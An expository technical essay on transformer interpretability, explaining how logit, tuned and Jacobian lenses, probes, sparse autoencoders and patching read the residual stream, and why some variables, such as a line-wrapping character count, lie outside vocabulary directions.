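# Variables in the residual stream that correspond to no word in the vocabulary

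## The residual stream and the tools that read it as words

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. It computes this prediction through many layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. One common approach translates a list from the middle of the network into the vocabulary items that it most strongly promotes. The result is easy to read but may be incomplete, because a model can depend on a quantity that it never expresses in words.

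Line wrapping is a plain case. Old emails, source code and court rulings often break their lines at a fixed width, and a model that continues such a text has to predict the breaks as well as the words. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies this task in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of its sample texts is the opening of the Gettysburg Address, wrapped at 40 characters. The third line ends after "in Liberty, and", at 39 characters, because a space and the word "dedicated" would bring it to 49. The model isn't given the width and has to infer it from earlier line breaks. Each break sets bounds on the width, because the last word fit and the next one would not have, and the first two breaks in this text narrow it to 40 or 41 characters. To put the next break in the right place, the model has to count the characters since the previous break, subtract that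 count from the estimated width, and compare the remainder with the length of the next word. It has to do this without seeing the page, since its input is a sequence of integers.

The model's most likely output at that point is a line break. Gurnee and colleagues report that by the third line of such a text, the model predicts line breaks in the right places with high probability. The number 39 occurs neither in the text nor in the output. Suppose a researcher takes the model's internal numbers at the "and" that ends the line and lists the words they stand for. The list might contain numerals close to 39, "line", the line break itself, "dedicated", or fragments that make no sense. If it contains no numeral, either the model has not counted or its count is in a form that such a list cannot express. To tell which, we need to know what the internal numbers are and how the list is produced.

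### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model's vocabulary is a fixed set of tokens, such as words, parts of words, punctuation marks and line breaks. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 of them. For each token of the input, the model looks up a vector in a table called the embedding matrix. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. It has $d$ entries, where $d$ is 1,600 in the largest version of GPT-2.

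Everything after the lookup is addition, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) lay out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Write $h_{\ell,t}$ for the residual stream at token position $t$ when it enters layer $\ell$. The layer contains two blocks, an attention block and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", also known as a feed-forward block), and each adds its output to the vector:

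$$h^{\text{mid}}_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell,1},\dots,h_{\ell,t}), \qquad h_{\ell+1,t} = h^{\text{mid}}_{\ell,t} + \text{MLP}_\ell(h^{\text{mid}}_{\ell,t}).$$

Attention moves information between positions. Each of the block's several heads gives every position $j$ up to the current position $t$ a weight $a_{t,j}$, which depends on how well a "query" computed from the current vector matches a "key" computed from the vector at position $j$. The head then adds $\sum_{j \le t} a_{t,j} W_{OV} h_{\ell,j}$ to the vector at the current position, where $W_{OV}$ is a matrix learned for that head during training. In the wrapping task, the lengths of the earlier words on a line can reach the vector at the line's last word only through attention.

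The MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix $W_{\text{out}}$: $\text{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}} h)$. In current models, a normalization step before each block rescales the vector to a standard size, in some designs after subtracting the mean of its entries. The formulas above omit this step.

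Because blocks only add to the residual stream, it works as a shared memory. An early block can write a quantity there and a much later block can read it, each through its own matrices. Blocks could pass along how full the current line of text is this way and, in principle, the position of each word in the text. Older models add a position vector to the embedding at the start, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, that current models typically apply positional information inside the attention computation instead. In such a model, the residual stream starts with no positional information, and the layers add any that it later holds.

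Only at the end do tokens come back in. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row of length $d$ for each vocabulary token. The model normalizes the final vector and multiplies:

$$\text{logits}_t = W_U\, \text{norm}(h_{\text{final},t}).$$

The logit of a token is thus the inner product of that token's row with the normalized vector, large when the two point in similar directions. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. (Some papers write vectors as rows, with $W_U$ on the right. The content is the same.)

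The final vector is the sum of the embedding and all the block outputs, and multiplication by $W_U$ distributes over that sum. Ferrando and colleagues show that if we treat the scale of the final normalization as a constant, every attention head and every MLP block contributes separately to every logit. This makes it tempting to apply $W_U$ before the model does.

### Three vocabulary readouts

The simplest way to do so is the logit lens, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, credit to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who introduced it in 2020. Seen from the entrance of layer $\ell$, the model's output is

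$$\text{softmax}\Big(W_U\, \text{norm}\big(h_\ell + \textstyle\sum_{k \ge \ell} F_k\big)\Big),$$

where $F_k$ is everything that layer $k$ will add. The logit lens sets the whole sum to zero:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{norm}(h_\ell)).$$

It needs no training and no data. A researcher sorts the resulting probabilities and reads off the top tokens, layer by layer.

Applying $W_U$ at layer $\ell$ assumes that a direction in the residual stream means the same thing there as at the last layer. There is some reason to expect this, since each layer only adds to its input, but a later block need not keep a quantity in the same direction. Applying $W_U$ early also treats the updates from later layers as zero, which is a rather arbitrary choice. Belrose and colleagues point out that if those layers add some constant vector on average, the final normalization and $W_U$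 receive an input unlike those the model normally gives them, and the output may be nonsense.

Their own method, the tuned lens, addresses both problems with a learned map for each layer, which they call a translator:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the average of the missing updates. The matrix $A_\ell$ re-expresses the residual stream vector in the coordinates of the last layer. This is needed because the pattern of variances and correlations among the entries of the residual stream changes with depth, and a few entries with very large variance may appear at one layer and not at another. "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" calls this change representational drift. Training keeps the model frozen, starts each $A_\ell$ at the identity, and adjusts $A_\ell$ and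 $b_\ell$ to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the model's final output and the lens's output at the same position. Because the lens keeps the original $W_U$, the learned matrix has $d \times d$ entries. A new unembedding for each layer would need a row for every token, and the vocabulary of BLOOM, one of the models tested, has more than 250,000.

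A user of the tuned lens assumes that an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) is enough to bridge the remaining layers, but the choice of training target arguably matters more. The objective rewards a translator only for using information in $h_\ell$ that helps predict the model's final output. In the wrapped-line example, at the "and" that ends the third line, the final output gives a line break high probability and the numeral 39 almost none. A tuned lens that met its objective perfectly would reproduce exactly this distribution at every layer, even if the vector clearly encoded the count.

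Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, proposed a third readout, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It replaces the learned map with a measured one. Nudge the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ by a small amount, and the final residual stream moves a little too, at position $t$ and, by way of attention, at later positions $t'$. For small nudges the relation is linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian $\partial h_{\text{final},t'} / \partial h_{\ell,t}$, describes it. On a single prompt this matrix mixes two things, the general tendency of a direction to make the model produce some word and the particular use to which this prompt puts it. Averaging is meant to keep the general part:

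$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the paper, the average is over one thousand sequences of 128 tokens from text that resembles the model's training data. By default, the paper takes derivatives of the second-to-last layer, because the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts. The rows of $W_U J_\ell$ are the J-lens vectors, one for each token. The paper's J-space is the set of vectors that can be built from a few J-lens vectors with non-negative weights. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

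A toy layer shows how the logit lens and the J-lens differ. Let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular directions of length one, where $b$ strongly promotes the token "spider" and $a$ promotes no token in particular. Suppose the layer adds $b$ to the stream in proportion to the amount of $a$ already present. The logit lens, applied to $a$ before this layer, does not rank "spider" high. The Jacobian of the layer is $I + b a^\top$, which turns $a$ into $a + b$, so the J-lens does rank "spider" high. Now suppose the layer adds $b$ in half of all contexts and subtracts it in the other half. The average Jacobian is then the identity, so the J-lens no longer ranks "spider" high, even though $a$ changes the probability of that token in every context.

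The J-lens assumes that effects are roughly linear and point the same way across most contexts. It also requires a concept to have its own token. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues give the example of "prompt injection", which appears in the lens as two separate tokens that the reader has to put together. They describe the tuned lens's objective as correlational and their own construction as causal. That distinction is fair, but the causal effect is an average over other texts, so it doesn't establish whether a direction has any effect in the prompt under study.

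All three lenses return a ranked list of tokens for any vector, even one whose role in the model has nothing to do with choosing a word, because a softmax over the vocabulary always has a top entry.

### Tools that bypass the vocabulary

A researcher who already suspects which quantity to look for can train a probe to predict it. For the line count, the researcher collects residual-stream vectors from many positions in wrapped text, labels each with the number of characters since the last line break, and fits a simple predictor, such as $\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(W_P h)$ with one row of $W_P$ for each possible count. The probe does not use $W_U$. If it predicts well on new text, the count can be decoded from the vector.

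The probe must be simple. The tokens on the line determine how many characters it has, so a decoder powerful enough to recover those tokens could count the characters itself, and we would learn nothing about the model from its success. Researchers therefore usually restrict probes to linear maps. They often also run a control, such as fitting the same probe to arbitrary labels, to see how much of the accuracy comes from the probe's capacity. Even then, as Zhang and colleagues stress, a high score does not establish that the model uses the property.

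Probes find only what someone thought to label. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. The idea behind them is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents many more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, only a few of which are active at a time. An SAE is a small separate network that tries to undo this packing. It encodes a residual-stream vector as a much longer list of activations and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

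$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training the SAE minimizes $\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|a\|_1$. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second pushes most entries of $a$ to zero. Zhang and colleagues report that $a$ is typically 16 to 128 times longer than $h$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one SAE feature, a direction in the residual stream.

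Features come without names, so researchers interpret them by looking at the texts on which each is most active. A feature that fired only near the end of a full line would be noticeable from those texts, whether or not any token describes it. A common shortcut is to multiply the feature's direction by $W_U$ and label it with the top tokens, but that label is a logit-lens readout and relies on the same assumptions. SAEs also have their own weaknesses, including the compute needed to train one for each layer and the part of $h$ that the reconstruction misses.

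(There are also methods that generate a free-text description of an activation. They can express relations between concepts, which no ranked list does, but Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues warn of descriptions with no basis in the activation.)

Lenses, probes and SAEs don't change the model's computation. To test whether a part of that computation matters, researchers change it and let the model continue. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, copy an internal vector from one run into the other, and measure the change in the output. For example, one could take the vector at the last word of a 20-character line and insert it at the end of the 39-character line. If the model now continues the line instead of breaking it, something in that vector affects line wrapping. It is less clear what that something is, because the patch also copies the identity of the word and everything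 else stored at that position. Ablation removes part of the vector by setting it to zero or to an average value. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction $v$ to the vector $h$, giving $h + \alpha v$.

A swap is more selective, as it exchanges one concept for another and is meant to leave the rest alone. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues perform it with J-lens vectors. Let $v_s$ be the vector for the concept to remove and $v_t$ the vector for its replacement, and put them side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$. The two are generally not perpendicular, so a plain inner product would count their overlap twice. The pseudoinverse $V^\dagger$ avoids this and gives the coordinates $c = V^\dagger h$. The patched vector is

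$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $\sigma$ (here not the nonlinearity of an SAE) exchanges the two entries. With $c = (3,\ 0.5)$, for example, the operation subtracts $2.5\,v_s$ and adds $2.5\,v_t$. The part of $h$ perpendicular to both stays as it was. The same recipe works with directions from other sources, and for a quantity that no token names it has to, since there is then no J-lens vector to swap.

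### Presence, visibility and use

These tools test different things about a quantity such as the line count: whether the residual stream contains that information, whether a vocabulary readout shows it, and whether the model uses it. Disagreements about what a model "represents" are often about which of these is meant.

The weakest claim is that the variable is present in the vector, and a probe or an SAE feature can support it. A failed probe is poor evidence of absence, because the vector may encode the variable in a nonlinear form that the probe cannot fit.

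Whether a variable shows up in a lens depends on the lens as much as on the vector. Even if the vocabulary has a token for 39, a count of 39 appears only if the model stores it in a direction that the lens maps to a high score for that token. When a variable does not appear, there are four possible reasons, and the list of tokens looks the same for each: the information may be missing, the layer's coordinates may not match those of $W_U$, the concept may have no single-token name, or later blocks may read the variable without using it to promote any token.

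A word that does appear can mislead in the opposite direction. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, uses the example of asking a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The unstated intermediate answer, or bridge entity, is "spider". The model might reach "eight" without using "spider", even if a readout ranks "spider" near the top. Such a readout looks convincing largely because the reader already expects to see the word.

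Only an intervention gives direct evidence of whether a model uses a variable, and that evidence applies only to the behaviour tested. A model might use the line count to decide where to break a line but not to answer a question about the line's length. If an ablation has no effect, the model may still use the variable, since later layers may rebuild what was removed. A positive result is stronger evidence, but a large edit can push the residual stream into a state that no real text produces, and the model's response then shows little about how it normally works.

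## What the algebra of vocabulary projections allows and rules out

The residual stream has almost no directions that $W_U$ maps to exactly zero, because a vocabulary has far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. A model therefore has almost no room to keep a line count where no lens would ever show it.

### More tokens than dimensions

A vector leaves every logit at zero only if it is perpendicular to every row of $W_U$. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, lists the matrix sizes for three open models. GPT-OSS-120B has 201,088 rows of length 2,880, Gemma-2-2B has 256,000 of length 2,304, and Qwen2.5-1.5B has 151,936 of length 1,536. For GPT-OSS-120B, the vector would have to satisfy about 200,000 equations in 2,880 unknowns. A nonzero solution exists only if all the rows lie in a subspace of fewer than 2,880 dimensions. This has probability zero in a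 randomly initialized matrix, and nothing in ordinary training forces it. So $W_U$ normally has full column rank, meaning its rows span the whole space and $W_U h = 0$ only when $h = 0$.

It follows that the full list of logits $z = W_U h$ loses nothing. The vector can be computed back from it:

$$h = (W_U^\top W_U)^{-1} W_U^\top z.$$

Any linear probe on the normalized vector $h$ therefore has an exact equivalent on the logits $z$. If the line count is linearly decodable from $h$, it is also linearly decodable from the 201,088 logits, but researchers miss it because they usually read only the top ten.

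*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the J-lens vectors of a layer also typically span the full residual stream. In roughly the first third of the layers, however, a small fraction of the dimensions captures most of the variance among these vectors, so their exact rank there gives little information about how they are spread.

### What the output computation discards exactly

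The model's last steps discard very little of the final residual vector $h$. Adding a constant to all logits doesn't change the softmax output, so a direction $u$ with the same inner product with every token's row has no effect on the probabilities. At most one such direction can exist if $W_U$ has full column rank, and usually there is none. The final normalization discards the vector's length, so $h$ and $3h$ give the same output. GPT-2's LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which removes the component along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. The RMSNorm in newer models such as LLaMA 2 only rescales the vector.

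The mean, the overall length and the constant-shift direction give a model little room to store a variable. In a model that applies LayerNorm before each block, the blocks don't receive the mean either, so a variable stored there would be useless. Normalization also removes the overall length from each block's input, although a longer vector makes later additions count for less. Blocks could read the constant-shift direction, if there is one, but a large component along it would increase the length that the final normalization divides by, and so flatten the probabilities.

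When researchers say that a variable has no vocabulary counterpart, they must therefore mean something weaker. They may mean that its direction barely changes the logits, that no short list of token vectors adds up to it, that its scores are spread over the vocabulary, or that no single token names it. These conditions often occur together, but none implies the others.

### Directions that barely move the logits

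Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, uses the singular value decomposition $W_U = U \Sigma V^\top$ to make the idea of a weak effect precise. The right singular vectors, which are the columns of $V$, are perpendicular unit vectors in the residual stream. The singular value $\sigma_i = \|W_U v_i\|$ is the length of the logit vector that $v_i$ produces. The dark space is the span of the 5% of right singular vectors with the smallest singular values. In LLaMA 2 13B, whose residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, that is 256 directions.

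Every vector then splits into two perpendicular parts. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, write the split as

$$h = h_\perp + h_{\text{d}}, \qquad h_{\text{d}} = V_{\text{dark}} V_{\text{dark}}^\top h,$$

and describe the dark part $h_{\text{d}}$ as largely invisible to vocabulary-level readouts.

The 5% cutoff is a convention. For LLaMA 2 13B, Cancedda finds one very large singular value, then a long tail that declines only at the end. That late decline gives some reason to single out the last few percent, but it doesn't mark an exact boundary. Kuleshova and colleagues treat the dimension of the dark space as a setting to tune when they build a hallucination detector from it.

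A small example shows how much a vector can hold in such a direction. Take a residual stream with three dimensions and a vocabulary of four tokens, with these rows in $W_U$:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{east} &= (1, 0, \varepsilon), & \text{west} &= (-1, 0, \varepsilon), \\ \text{north} &= (0, 1, -\varepsilon), & \text{south} &= (0, -1, -\varepsilon), \end{aligned} \qquad \varepsilon = 0.01.$$

The matrix $W_U^\top W_U$ is diagonal with entries $2$, $2$ and $4\varepsilon^2$, so the singular values are about 1.41, 1.41 and 0.02. All three are positive and the rank is full. The third axis plays the part of the dark space. (If all four rows had ended in $+\varepsilon$, this axis would be a constant-shift direction, and softmax would ignore it.)

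Now let the activation be $h = (1, 0, 5)$. Its squared length is 26, and the third coordinate accounts for 25 of that, about 96%. The logits are 1.05 for "east", −0.95 for "west", and −0.05 each for "north" and "south". Without the third coordinate they would be 1, −1, 0 and 0, so it changes each logit by only 0.05. If we apply softmax without normalizing first, the probability of "east" is 55.5% with the third coordinate and 53.4% without it.

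The 5 is still recoverable from the output. Adding the logits of "east" and "west" and subtracting those of "north" and "south" gives 0.20, and dividing by $4\varepsilon = 0.04$ gives 5. Dividing by such a small number magnifies errors, so an error of 0.01 in the sum becomes an error of 0.25 in the answer. A neuron in the next layer with input weights $(0, 0, 1)$ avoids this problem because it receives the value 5 directly.

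Because of normalization, a component with almost no direct effect on the logits can still make a prediction much less confident. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which is 2.94 with the third coordinate and 0.58 without it. As a result, the probability of "east" is 35% with the third coordinate and 72% without it, while the order of the four tokens stays the same.

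Real models use this route. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) measures how much of each last-layer neuron's output falls in the directions where $W_U$ is close to zero. It reports that the neurons with the largest share there have the largest effects through the final normalization, in both GPT-2 Small and LLaMA 2 7B. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), ablating the top three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowers the entropy of the output by over 3% and changes the loss by only 0.1%. The same ablation changes neither in a version of the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. So "dark" means a weak direct effect on which token ranks first, not the absence of any effect on the output.

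The dark space is defined by $W_U$, so it applies to the logit lens. The J-lens uses $W_U J_\ell$, which has its own singular vectors. If a later block usually turns the third coordinate of the example into a higher logit for "east", that coordinate is clearly visible with the J-lens even though it is dark for the logit lens.

A direction can also have a strong effect on the logits and still be unreadable. Miyashita looked at which tokens each leading singular direction promotes. In Gemma-2-2B, where the largest singular value is 409.66 and the next is 107.16, the strongest direction promotes words in pre-nineteenth-century English spelling, with the long s that resembles an f. In GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest direction promotes mostly punctuation and common function words. Although these directions move the logits more than any others, a variable stored along one of them would produce a list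 of tokens unrelated to its meaning.

### Vectors that no short list of tokens adds up to

The J-space draws the line elsewhere. It asks how many token vectors it takes to build an activation, and allows only a few. For J-lens vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ and a sparsity level $k$, the J-space is

$$\mathcal{F}_k = \bigcup_{|S| = k} \Big\{ \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i \;:\; a_i \ge 0 \Big\}.$$

Each choice of $k$ tokens contributes one cone, the set of all their non-negative combinations. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues typically take $k$ to be no more than 25, because about that many J-lens vectors are active above chance at a time. (Their appendix describes cones in words, but its formula writes linear spans, which would also admit negative coefficients. The difference matters for a vector like $-v_{\text{spider}}$, which lies in the span of "spider" but not in its cone.)

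With 201,088 tokens there are more than $10^{107}$ ways to choose 25 of them. Each cone is at most 25-dimensional, though, and even that many 25-dimensional pieces fill none of the volume of a space with thousands of dimensions. Strictly speaking, then, almost every vector lies outside the J-space, just as no vector lies outside the span. Membership is the wrong question in both cases. What carries information is the distance

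$$d_k(x) = \min_{y \in \mathcal{F}_k} \|x - y\|.$$

The nearest point $y$ is the J-space component of $x$, and $x - y$ is the remainder. The two are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to that of $x$, and each can be described as a share of that total. Unlike the dark part $h_{\text{d}}$, the remainder can have large inner products with many token vectors, and a second round of decomposition would generally find more tokens in it. It is the part of $x$ left over after fitting 25 tokens, and it shrinks with a larger $k$.

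The four-token example shows how sensitive this can be. Let $J_\ell$ be the identity, so that the rows of $W_U$ are the J-lens vectors. With $k = 1$, the best approximation to $(1, 0, 5)$ is about 1.05 times "east", and 96% of the squared norm stays in the remainder. With $k = 2$ the remainder vanishes, because

$$(1, 0, 5) = 250.5 \cdot \text{east} + 249.5 \cdot \text{west}.$$

This is a valid non-negative combination of two tokens, but it is useless as a description of the vector. The two tokens cancel almost completely along the first axis. Each copy of their sum leaves a hundredth of a unit, and these remainders add up to 5.

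Gradient pursuit, the approximate solver used in the J-space work, would probably not find this combination in practice. It adds tokens greedily and takes one gradient step after each addition. Here it would give "west" a coefficient of about 0.1 in its second step and leave the remainder at roughly 96%. The measured J-space component thus depends on the solver as well as the definition. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues mention one possible refinement, restricting the method to well-conditioned sets of tokens, which would exclude combinations of this kind.

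The boundary also depends on which vectors the dictionary contains. The paper's appendix compares two candidate spaces by how well each approximates the model's activations, averaged over data. On that measure, adding vectors for multi-token phrases can only enlarge the space. A concept that takes forty token vectors to represent might then take only one, even though the model hasn't changed.

### Diffuse readouts and missing names

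Lens-kurtosis applies to a single direction, such as an SAE feature. Multiply the direction $v$ by $W_U J_\ell$ to get one score $z_i$ for each of the $n$ tokens, and compute the excess kurtosis of those scores:

$$\kappa(v) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \frac{z_i - \bar{z}}{\sigma_z} \right)^4 - 3,$$

where $\bar z$ and $\sigma_z$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. Scores with a bell-shaped distribution give a value near 0. If one token scored 1 and all the others 0, the value would be close to the size of the vocabulary. Actual features are nowhere near that extreme. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a feature for numeric limits, whose top tokens are "limit" in several spellings and languages, has $\kappa = 20.9$ and is already at the 99.9th percentile. A feature for the loop variable of a decrementing for-loop has $\kappa = 0.3$.

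Because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the spread, $\kappa$ doesn't depend on how strongly a direction acts. A direction that raised only one token's logit, and only by a thousandth, would be very dark but have an enormous $\kappa$. If a direction strongly raised half the vocabulary's logits and lowered the other half by the same amount, it would be bright but have the lowest possible value, −2. High kurtosis also doesn't establish that a feature represents an idea the model is working with. Features that fire just before the model outputs a particular token also have sharply peaked readouts, and Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues put those in a separate "motor" category.

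The remaining sense concerns names. Like "prompt injection", many concepts have a name that the tokenizer splits. In a transcript about blackmail, the J-lens shows the fragment "black". In a question whose unstated intermediate answer is photosynthesis, it shows "phot". To get around this, the J-lens paper constructs what it calls a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words $w$, Claude writes short passages that stop just before $w$ would naturally come. The researchers average the residual stream at the last position of those passages to get $\mu_w$, and compute

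$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} (\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance over the passages for all words and $\lambda$ is a small constant.

Stein's lemma links the template lens to the J-lens. For a Gaussian vector $x$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and a smooth function $g$, it states that $\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}[g(x)(x - \mu)]$. If $g$ is the probability that the text continues with $w$, the left side is an average derivative, which is roughly what the J-lens measures for a single token. The right side requires only averages of activations, so $w can have any number of tokens. Activations aren't Gaussian, so the lemma motivates the template lens but doesn't prove that it works. Still, the template lens does read out "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words, so at least some of what the J-lens misses is missed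 only because the tokenizer splits the word into several tokens.

Other variables have no name, whether a single word or a longer phrase. One can write passages that lead up to the word "photosynthesis", but it is hard to think of passages that would lead up to "the first digit of a page range".

### Effects that cancel in the average

A better dictionary would not cure the cancellation in the toy layer that promoted "spider" in half of all contexts and suppressed it in the other half. The same thing can happen to a variable that decides every answer. Suppose a text names two colours, red and blue, in either order, and then indicates whether to repeat the first or the second. Let $s = +1$ if the model should repeat the first colour and $s = -1$ if the second. Let $c = +1$ if red came first and $c = -1$ if blue did. A model that answers correctly might compute

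$$\text{logit}(\text{red}) - \text{logit}(\text{blue}) = c\,s.$$

In every such text, $s$ decides the answer, and flipping it flips the output. The derivative of the logit difference with respect to $s$ is $c$. If the two orders are equally common, its average is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial (c\,s)}{\partial s}\right] = \mathbb{E}[c] = \tfrac{1}{2}(+1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) = 0.$$

This is an elementary illustration and no measurement of any real model, but it describes what variables that steer attention can be expected to do. Say one attention head carries out the task. It puts weight $a(s)$ on the first colour and $1 - a(s)$ on the second, and copies whatever it attends to. Write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the two colours. The head's contribution to the logit of a token $w$ is $a(s)\,\mathbf{1}[x_1 = w] + (1 - a(s))\,\mathbf{1}[x_2 = w]$, where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets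 is true and 0 otherwise. Its derivative is

$$a'(s)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[x_1 = w] - \mathbf{1}[x_2 = w]\big).$$

If every word is equally likely to come first or second, whatever the value of $s$, this averages to zero for every token in the vocabulary. The variable $s$ selects a position in the text, and the model's output then depends on the word at that position.

The lens would still list tokens for $s$. The average Jacobian contains the identity, so the lens lists whichever tokens $W_U$ assigns to the direction that carries $s$. These tokens need not relate to order or colour. "First" or "second" could appear if the model also tended to output those words in other texts when this direction was active, but the head works just as well whether or not it does.

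A tuned lens does no better when applied before the head. If $s$ and $c$ are independent and each is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, the product $c\,s$ is uncorrelated with both, so the best linear prediction of it from $s$ and $c$ is zero. A probe trained to predict $s$ would recover it easily. Averaging the squared derivative would also help, since $c^2 = 1$ in every context. We could then see that $s$ matters, but not which tokens it favours.

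Two results from the J-lens paper bear on this indirectly. The first concerns the weights of the attention heads. Directions well aligned with the J-space connect strongly to the matrices that determine what attention moves between positions. They connect less strongly, though still more than random directions do, to the query and key matrices, which determine where attention goes. We would expect this if many of the signals that steer attention lie outside the J-space, but the measurement follows J-space directions into the heads rather than starting from those signals.

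The other result comes from a variant of the lens that holds attention patterns fixed while computing the Jacobians, by blocking the query and key gradients. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the paper finds that different ways of computing the lens give fairly consistent results, and that blocking these gradients can even increase the causal effect of the resulting vectors. If changes in attention pushed the output in a consistent direction across texts, leaving them out should make the lens worse. It may not get worse because the effects of these changes cancel across texts, or because the path through attention patterns is weak on average.

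### Why training can produce such variables

It may seem odd that a network trained only to predict tokens would learn quantities with no consistent effect on any token. The training signal, however, is not an average Jacobian. Let $L$ be the next-token loss summed over a text, $p_{t'}$ the predicted probabilities at position $t'$, and $y_{t'}$ the vector with a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. Leaving out the final normalization, the gradient at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ is

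$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} = \sum_{t' \ge t} \left( \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right)^{\!\top} W_U^\top (p_{t'} - y_{t'}).$$

The Jacobian here is computed on the same text as the model errors it multiplies. The sum runs over all later positions, so a quantity that has no effect on the next token still receives a gradient if a later layer at a later position can use it.

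In the colour example, let $f = \pm 1$ be the cue in the text that indicates which colour to repeat, and let an early block write $s = w f$ with an adjustable weight $w$. The correct answer is red when $cf = +1$ and blue when $cf = -1$. The loss on the answer is then

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-(cf)(c\,s)}\right) = \log(1 + e^{-w}),$$

because $c^2 = f^2 = 1$. Its derivative, $-1/(1 + e^{w})$, is negative in every text. Each example pushes $w$ upward whether the answer is red or blue, so training strengthens $s$ steadily even though its average effect on every token is zero.

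Models may also benefit from keeping such quantities out of the strong directions of $W_U$, because anything that remains there at the last layer shifts the logits and can spoil the prediction. Cancedda started from the idea that models might hold long-range information in the dark space to keep it from interfering with the next token, but found that LLaMA 2 uses the space chiefly to give attention heads a harmless place to attend. Kuleshova and colleagues found that disturbing the dark part at positions other than the first token makes models rely less on the text they are given, which is closer to Cancedda's original idea.

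Besides using weak directions, a model can also store a variable in a strong direction and have later blocks remove it by the end of the last layer. No block reads the final vector, so anything left in it can affect only the prediction at its own position, either directly through the logits or through the normalization.

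## How much residual-stream variance lies outside vocabulary directions

Determining how much of a real activation a short list of token vectors covers requires measurement. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that in Claude Sonnet 4.5, such a list covers rather little. In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors per activation fit better than chance, and they explain at most 10% more of the variance than random directions do. How to interpret this figure depends on the random-direction control, the limit of 25 vectors, and the definition of variance.

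The explained share is a share of an activation's squared length. Subtracting the average activation first would make it a share of variance, but in describing the main measurement, the researchers don't say whether they did this.

### Where the count of 25 comes from

Gradient pursuit can keep adding token vectors, and each one improves the fit slightly, as any extra variable does in a regression. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore compare the J-lens vectors with an equally large control set of random directions. They define the occupancy of an activation as the number $K$ at which one more J-lens vector improves the reconstruction by less than one more random direction does. For example, the count continues if the tenth J-lens vector removes 0.6% of the squared length and the tenth random direction removes 0.4%. It has stopped by the thirtieth if that J-lens vector removes 0.3%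 and the thirtieth random direction removes 0.35%.

Occupancy is near zero in the first third of the layers. It then climbs to a median of about 25 across contexts and stays there from roughly 38% to 92% of the model's depth, a range the researchers call the workspace layers.

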